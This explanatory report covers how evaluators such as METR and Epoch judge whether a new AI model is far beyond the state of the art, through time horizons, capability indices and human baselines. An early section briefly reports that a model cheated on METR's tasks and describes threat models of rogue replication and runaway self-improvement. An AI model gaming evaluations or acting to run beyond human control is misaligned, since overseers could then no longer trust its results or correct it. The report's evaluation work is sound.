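# Judging whether a new AI model is significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks

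## What the judgement claims and why evaluators make it

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and sometimes outside evaluators test how well the model writes software and does AI research, the work of designing, training and testing AI models. They compare the results with the state of the art, which is the best performance any existing model has shown on the same kind of task. A model far beyond the state of the art could bring dangers that nobody has yet had to handle, so safety decisions often depend on this comparison. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, concluded that the capabilities of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software and research tasks were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art".

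METR therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human researchers. It also did not believe that Sol reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI found that no GPT-5.6 model reached even High, the level below Critical.

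The evidence was weaker than the conclusion. METR had no usable measurement of its own, because the result varied enormously depending on how it treated the model's cheating. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company whose model it was testing. The trend is based on earlier models, so it would have led an evaluator to expect typical performance from Sol even if Sol had been an exception. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the text. METR understood their review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

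### What evaluators test

A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. When the problems are whole jobs of work, evaluators usually call the set a task suite. METR used three suites, with 170 tasks in all, to evaluate an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. One of METR's software tasks is to write a text-based adventure game that meets a written specification, which METR estimates would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One of its research tasks, about a day's work, is to recover the performance of a small language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model) have been shuffled. Some of the research tasks come from RE-Bench, a suite of seven machine-learning research environments in which scoring well requires running experiments as well as writing code.

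A language model by itself only produces text. To do software or research tasks, it has to work as an agent. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to produce its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer. The program around the model, called the harness or scaffold, also supplies the tools, the instructions and some form of memory. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance, such as by improving the harness or allowing the model more computation. Poor elicitation can make a strong model look ordinary, which is why METR asked OpenAI in 2025 to confirm that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically.

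### The argument from earlier models

METR's 2025 evaluation covered two dangers. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise sets off a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of humans. *When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants disagreed on how likely a dramatic acceleration of AI research is, but thought the possibility justified preparing now.

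Short tests cannot show directly that a model is incapable of all this. Evaluators therefore argue by comparison:

1. People have used earlier models, and the feared harm has not followed.
2. The new model is not much more capable than those models.
3. So the new model is unlikely to bring that harm.

METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similar. It had already found that "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to pose either danger, and it now found that the new model was an incremental improvement. Developers reason the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, notes that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions).

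The comparison is also quick. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its capability tests before the model's release in September. METR's attempt to measure directly how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic involved staff interviews and a period of data analysis lasting about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and few releases are held back that long.

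The claim that harm has not followed from earlier models is weaker than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk from automated research, and judged the evidence inadequate. It accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key domain since its release. That is evidence, but much of the relevant use happens inside AI companies, where the public cannot see it. The harm may also come gradually. METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. A doubled pace is still far from the catastrophe that METR had in mind a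 year before, but anyone who claims that the harm has not followed now needs to specify how much acceleration they mean and how it is measured.

The claim that the new model is not much more capable can be wrong because the model underperformed in testing or because the tasks were too easy to separate it from its predecessor. More generally, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI is automating research in practice. In 2025, METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it said it had not verified, including that training had not suppressed the relevant capabilities.

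Even if both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. A small gain in reliability could be the last thing an agent needs to work without supervision. A developer might also give an equally capable model wider permissions. METR allowed for this by defining incremental development as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change to the model's architecture or to what it can do in its surroundings. It conceded that the definition was close to circular. If METR forecasts that incremental development will be safe, a much stronger successor cannot refute the forecast, because it does not count as incremental. METR said it would in future define such forecasts by inputs, such as months of development or computing power.

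If each new model is 20% better than the last on some measure, and evaluators call each gain minor, the total gain after thirteen models is more than tenfold, yet no one has reported a large advance. The argument then holds only if its first premise stays true, meaning that each model is in use long enough for people to learn what it does before it becomes the reference for the next. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, which left only sixty days to learn from Opus 5 in use. A sounder check is to compare each model with a fixed level of capability as well as with its predecessor. METR did a version of this in 2025. It estimated the most that six more months of progress could plausibly bring if the trend did not break, and compared that with what the two dangers would require.

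### Four meanings of "significant"

A good deal of disagreement about new models comes from the word "significant", which can mean that an advance is:

- unlikely to be the product of chance;
- large enough to matter in practice;
- faster than the past trend;
- enough to carry the model across a safety threshold.

An advance can be significant in one sense and not in another. In a hypothetical case, the best existing model completes 200 of the 400 tasks in a suite, and a new model completes 232. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide only about once in forty comparisons, so the difference is probably real. But the best score rose by about 40 tasks in earlier periods as long as the one between these two models, so the new model is slightly behind the trend. Engineers who try it find that the extra tasks are small jobs they seldom give to a model, and their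 work goes no faster. However, the developer has promised stronger security once any model completes 55% of the suite, and the new model completes 58%.

Real announcements show the same difference. OpenAI presented Sol as a new state of the art on one index of coding agents, scoring 80, 2.8 points above Fable 5. This does not contradict METR, since a model can hold a record without being significantly beyond the previous record holder. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, but in the same passage placed it on the expected trendline and well below the company's human engineers.

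METR uses the long-term trend to judge whether Sol reached the Critical level, but the trend only supports the claim that Sol was not unusually far ahead of existing models. To infer whether Sol crossed the Critical threshold, an evaluator must also know how far the best existing models were from it, because if they were just below it, an ordinary improvement would be enough to cross it. OpenAI's finding that Sol fell short of High gives some indication of that distance, though this again relies on the developer's word.

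### Earlier models, humans and the trend

Evaluators compare a new model with three baselines. They compare it with earlier models to learn whether experience with those models is still a guide, and with skilled humans to learn whether it could take over their work. They compare it with the trend to learn whether progress is running at the expected pace, so that plans and safeguards based on that pace will be ready in time.

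Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 addresses all three in one passage, and its finding on each could have been different without changing the other two. The company placed the model's research capabilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, judged it far from able to substitute for Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and found no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI.

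Judgements of the same models can differ widely depending on the baseline. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on an enlarged set of tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the models were doing well against the trend. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, which means the models were failing at a part of the job that METR's own researchers do.

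METR began its evaluation of Opus 5.5 with the practical question of whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It used the comparison with earlier models as one piece of evidence. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reported that METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1, without a discontinuous jump, and considered full automation of AI research unlikely.

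### Which models count as existing

What counts as the state of the art depends on whether the comparison includes only models the public can use or also those that only their developers can test. Companies often use new models in their own research before release, as the CSET workshop noted. Some models fall between these two groups because only some outside users have access to them. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its most capable "general-access" model, which leaves open the possibility that stronger models existed with restricted access. METR's 2025 projection allowed for hidden progress by assuming that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in internal use 60 days earlier.

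By late 2026, the choice of whether to count unreleased models could change the conclusion. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after seeing the company's internal data, which covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the public models alone could still be explained by one jump and an otherwise steady pace, but that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. He also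 gave Anthropic's previous estimate as about 1.7, so the newest models changed the figure less than his contrast between public and unreleased models suggests.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

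Which models a new one should be compared with depends on how the claim will be used. Anyone measuring the pace of progress should count every existing model, released or not. The safety argument from earlier models needs a narrower comparison because it relies on their record of use, and a model that finished training last month has hardly any. A developer's statement that a new model is no great advance over an unreleased one can therefore be true without giving the public any reason for reassurance.

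## Placing models on one scale: time horizons and capability indices

To judge how far a new model is ahead of earlier ones, evaluators need a common scale. Benchmark percentages do not provide one, because they depend on how hard the questions are as well as how good the model is. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the same version of GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a mock mathematics competition for school students and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems. If another model scored 40% on a third benchmark, evaluators could not tell from that score whether it was better or worse than GPT-5 mini.

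The improvement needed to gain one point on a single benchmark also depends on the starting score. As models improve, their scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while nearly every question is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest questions remain. METR and Epoch both describe this with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the curve rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. On this curve, going from 95% to 98% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 73%, and about eight times as much as going from 50% to 53%.

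A three-point gain near the top is also harder to trust, because it may come from a few questions, and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A benchmark cannot distinguish between models that score at the very bottom or top of its range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath.

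### From task results to a time horizon

METR's solution is to measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It gives each task a length, usually the average time of the skilled people who completed it, or an estimate if it has no usable times.
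2. It runs the model on each task several times, usually six to eight, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the results, with the success rate falling as the logarithm of the human time rises. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two as large as the step from one hour to two.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

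The formula for the curve is

> success rate = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon, since a task with t = h gives σ(0), or 50%. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The horizon for any other success rate p follows by rearranging the formula:

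> horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The 80% horizon is a quarter of h, so β is 1 and the odds of success are h to t. For a 16-hour task the odds are 4 to 16, or one success for every four failures, which is a 20% success rate. For a 2-hour task they are 2 to 1, or 67%. If β were 2, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours but would succeed on only 6% of 16-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β slightly below 1.

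A 50% horizon of 4 hours refers to tasks that take people 4 hours, not to how long the model works. The model may reliably succeed on some of those tasks and reliably fail on others. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the curve therefore reflects differences between tasks of similar length. A task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

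In a January 2026 note, one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The tasks and the confidence interval

The original 170 tasks came from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. One of them, finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, takes 9 minutes. RE-Bench supplied its seven tasks, each about 8 hours long. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR added these because earlier models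 could do almost nothing longer. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 5 from RE-Bench and the same 66 from SWAA.

Some tasks are closely related. For example, the tasks in one HCAST family involve making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make one can probably make another. METR therefore weights each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks instead of 16.

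METR estimates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, repeating the calculation many times on resampled data. In each round it draws task families at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on the tasks and attempts METR happened to use.

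*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) shows how wide the interval around a time horizon can be. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail.

### The March 2026 correction

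On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Its software had weighed each curve's probability against a penalty that grew with the square of the slope (METR, 2026). Statisticians often use such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to avoid extreme estimates, but this one made every curve flatter than the data justified.

The penalty raised strong models' 50% horizons, tended to lower those of weak models, and lowered 80% horizons for almost every model. A strong model passes most of the suite, so most of the data lie on tasks shorter than its horizon. The penalty flattened the curve through those results, which then fell more slowly and reached 50% at a longer task length. After the correction, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less.

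A 20% error is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but an error that raises the estimates for strong models and lowers them for weak ones exaggerates the gap evaluators want to measure. METR's tables from before March 2026 still contain the error.

METR also tested other reasonable ways to draw the curve. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The original curve is sensitive to failures on easy tasks. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures there pull the fit toward a shallower curve, which stays above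 50% for longer and can add hours to the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon has a related problem. When METR published its first result for Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that the model's advantage was mainly on longer tasks. METR's later analysis gives two reasons to doubt this. First, the penalty was still in place and was lowering 80% horizons. Second, when METR tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the best curve gave all models the same slope. If the slopes really are the same, the 50% and 80% horizons always rank models in the same order, and a lead on only one of them is probably due to noise.

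METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When it excluded its public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed the model's high scores on a few RE-Bench tasks. The intervals account for this dependence on particular tasks but not for errors in the human times. Because those times are noisy, the longest tasks tend to be ones whose length is overestimated. METR's rough correction for this would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR warns against relying on those figures.

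### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human times. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores that models achieve on it, and how capable each model is from the benchmarks it does well on. The formula from Ho and colleagues is

> predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. The slope reflects how varied the questions are. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability. If they range from easy to very hard, scores climb slowly, and the benchmark can separate models over a wider range.

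C, D and α are all unknown, so the fit estimates them together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and chose the estimates that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit can compare models even when they have no benchmark in common. If model A has a score only on an easy benchmark and model B only on a hard one, the models with scores on both show how much harder the second benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the idea to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

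Benchmark scores alone do not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It stresses that an index score means nothing in isolation, but that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

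That equality comes from the formula. A formula with a differently shaped curve would give different distances from the same data. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement.

Ho and colleagues' comparison of their capability estimates with METR's time horizons gives a more concrete sense of what a point means. Capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). GPT-5's capability of 2.65 on the paper's own scale converts to a 50% horizon of about 3 hours. METR's estimate was 2 hours 18 minutes on its original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged suite. When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was that 5 points on the public scale corresponded to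 one doubling of METR's horizon.

Epoch fits the index to all its data at once, so new benchmarks or scores can change a model's value even if its own results stay the same. The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially uncertain. When nearly every model scores close to zero, it is impossible to tell from the data whether a benchmark is hard or extremely hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the hardest ones. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch requires scores on at least four before it gives a model a value, to limit the noise.

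Changes to the method can move values too. Epoch has switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a weakness in how the new method handles perfect scores. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability unless the analyst replaces it with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement can change the result, since 99% corresponds to x = 4.6 on the logistic curve and 99.9% to x = 6.9. The strongest models have the most perfect scores, so this choice is likely to affect them most.

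Anthropic's combined benchmark index, which METR used to estimate the company's rate of progress, is adapted from the ECI. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and overlaps too little with Epoch's data for readers to compare the two sets of scores directly.

### When the two scales disagree

The two formulas have the same shape, but METR's uses the logarithm of human time where the ECI's uses benchmark difficulty. METR also gives each model its own slope, so the curves of two models can cross. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour, while one with a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 2 has an 80% horizon of 1½ hours. Which model is ahead therefore depends on the success rate. The ECI instead gives each benchmark its own slope, so the model with the higher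 index has the higher predicted score on every benchmark.

Real models can score above or below what a single scale predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model that specialises in code should rank higher by time horizon than by general index.

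Time horizons and capability indices probably rank o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differently. Ho and colleagues scored o1 slightly higher, at 2.28 against 2.22, but METR's time horizon was about 40 minutes for o1 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both gaps are small enough to be noise. A more prominent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which reached about 16 hours on METR's scale in May 2026. Gary Marcus responded to the resulting alarm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, noting that the model was not far off the trend on the ECI. That is a fair point about general capability, but it does not settle whether the model was unusually good at software.

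Epoch also publishes indices for particular fields, which fit this question better. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164, so using the general index to identify the state of the art in software would have given the wrong model.

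The scales also respond differently to new data. METR fits each model separately, so testing a new model cannot change an old model's horizon, but changing the tasks can. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore rose from about 16 to about 59. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, so those intervals were wide enough to allow very different estimates of the same advance.

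The latest horizons come from METR's November 2026 update, for which Kinniment and colleagues used a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a working week. The table compares this result with those of earlier models that have values on both scales. The horizons for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's estimates from January 2026, before the correction, and Timothy B. Lee gives the figure for o1.

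| Model | 50% time horizon | General ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 40 minutes | 143 |
| o3 | about 2 hours | 147 |
| GPT-5 | about 3½ hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 166 |

At 5 points per doubling, the 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra imply that Astra's horizon is about nine times as long as GPT-5's, or roughly 33 hours, close to a working week. The rule is less accurate between o1 and o3, where the horizon tripled while the index rose only 4 points. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to using such conversions to estimate what models can do in practice, because the hours describe benchmark tasks and real research work is messier.

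In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* announced a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Compared with Astra's earlier 166, this suggests a lead of 8 points, or more than one and a half doublings of the horizon by the rule of thumb. But Epoch published the two figures at different times, and each new fit can change both scores. A reliable comparison would take both scores from the same edition of the index, and for a claim about software it would use the software index.

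## Human baselines: who is timed, on what, and under which limits

A human baseline records how well or how fast people do the tasks that evaluators give to models. Evaluators can rank models without one, as the ECI does, but a ranking does not show whether the better model performs at the level of a student or a senior engineer. METR also uses the human times as task lengths, which set its difficulty scale. If the people METR timed were slow, every model's time horizon is too long. If they were slow on only some tasks, the gap between two models can also be wrong.

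Which people to measure depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because it aims to compare AI systems with the full range of human ability. That baseline would be useless for AI research, since most adults would fail nearly every task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses a narrower group of 24 people who have research experience directly related to their task and recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

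### How METR timed people

METR hired 140 contractors to attempt the HCAST tasks, and they made 563 attempts, about four each. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by the news site Transformer, quotes METR's HCAST paper on how the contractors were recruited and paid. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully.

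The contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, without AI tools, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task and dropped failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successful attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, but give the total as 558 attempts in one passage and 454 in another, so the success rate was between 51% and 63%.

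For each task, METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. METR reports that ordinary averages would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer across its data.

RE-Bench drew on the same contractors, but METR gave them a fixed 8 hours and told them to get the best score they could. Every RE-Bench task is therefore counted as 8 hours long, and the pass mark is the average score of people who spent between 7 and 9 hours on it. An agent that ends just below that average gets a zero, the same as one that achieves nothing. METR also let people use AI tools, which probably raised the pass mark and made it harder for models to reach.

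For the very short SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered. METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, far too much for a task that takes two seconds.

The time limit can determine whether humans or agents score higher. RE-Bench measured both at several budgets, and according to METR (2026), the agents did better than the humans when both had little time or money, and worse when both had a lot. An evaluator who had run RE-Bench only at the smallest budget could therefore have announced that AI had surpassed human experts at research engineering. The agents ran on models from 2024, so the budget at which humans overtook them is weak evidence about current models, but PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents try to reproduce published AI research, showed the same pattern.

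### Why the human times can be wrong

Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task, three finish after 4, 5 and 6 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.9 hours. Counting the two failures as at least 8 hours each raises the mean to at least 6 hours. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded. They dropped the failures anyway because many had causes that do not apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a contractor's lack of the right expertise.

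The failures matter a great deal in judging whether a model has overtaken people. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for models and got about 1½ hours, although METR was paying for up to 8. They consider this figure artificially low. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines the horizon as the point where a model's success curve crosses the human one, and the figure in the title is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by this definition would be 36 minutes. When two curves fall at a similar rate, a small change in either can move their crossing point enormously. The post's forecast of when AI would match humans moved much less, from early to late 2026.

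METR's contractors were also new to every task. To measure the effect, METR gave issues (requests to fix or change code) from one of its own software projects to both contractors and the project's maintainers. On the four issues with times for both groups, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could accept it. The models' success rates on these issues matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

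The gap on HCAST is probably smaller than 5 to 18 times, because METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge, but some gap remains. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors were much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter instead, but METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

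Many tasks have no measured human time. In the original suite, METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks, all from HCAST. METR reported that in the January 2026 suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had measured times. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the strongest models. METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks in that update.

To measure the errors, METR compared different people's successful attempts at the same task, and compared its estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 8 hours could therefore easily take 2 hours or 32. Under METR's statistical model, the average of three people's successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length in 80% of cases.

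Evaluators have started using AI models to estimate human times. *Think Fast* (2026) collected 733 attempts by 17 experts, showed Claude Opus 4.7 up to 50 problems from a field with their human times, and asked it to estimate the times for the rest. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 1.7 on average. That looks better than METR's own estimates, but the tasks are different, and the model had seen dozens of real times from the same field, which METR's researchers don't have for tasks of 20 or 30 hours. The method is also useful because it carries the noise in the human times through to the final uncertainty.

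### What wrong times do to a comparison between models

If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. In METR's formula, a model's success rate depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so doubling all the task lengths doubles every horizon and changes nothing else. If the factor is larger for longer tasks, the ratio between the two models' horizons changes. The table shows both cases for two hypothetical models.

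| Recorded human times | Horizon of model A | Horizon of model B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 hours | 16 hours | 4 |
| All twice too long | 8 hours | 32 hours | 4 |
| Correct at 4 hours, twice too long at 16 hours | 4 hours | 32 hours | 8 |

In the last row, the error grows steadily, so recorded time is proportional to true time to the power 1.5. A true ratio of 4 is therefore recorded as 8 (4^1.5). An evaluator who trusted the recorded times would report that Model B leads by three doublings of the horizon, when its real lead is two.

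The same error affects a long-term trend much less. METR's tasks range over a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks are recorded at twice their true length and the error builds up evenly over that range, the measured range is 14 doublings instead of 13, and a true doubling time of 7 months appears as about 6½ months. METR can therefore be right that such errors hardly affect its trend, even though they could still undermine a claim that one new model is far ahead of the last.

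When METR cut every recorded task length above 8 hours to 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15% and those of older models fell by less. This is a mild test, since a task recorded at 6 hours may really take 2, but it confirms that errors in long tasks mainly affect the newest models. METR has acknowledged that if it systematically overestimated or underestimated the lengths of its long tasks, most of which have no measured times, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

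It is hard to guess whether errors in human completion times understate or overstate a strong model's lead. Excluding failed attempts makes long tasks look too short, which understates the lead, but random noise tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, which overstates it.

Even if human times were measured perfectly, equal ratios between time horizons would not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For today's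 strongest models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes, equal ratios come closer to representing equal improvements than they did for the models of 2023.

### Witkin's criticism and METR's position

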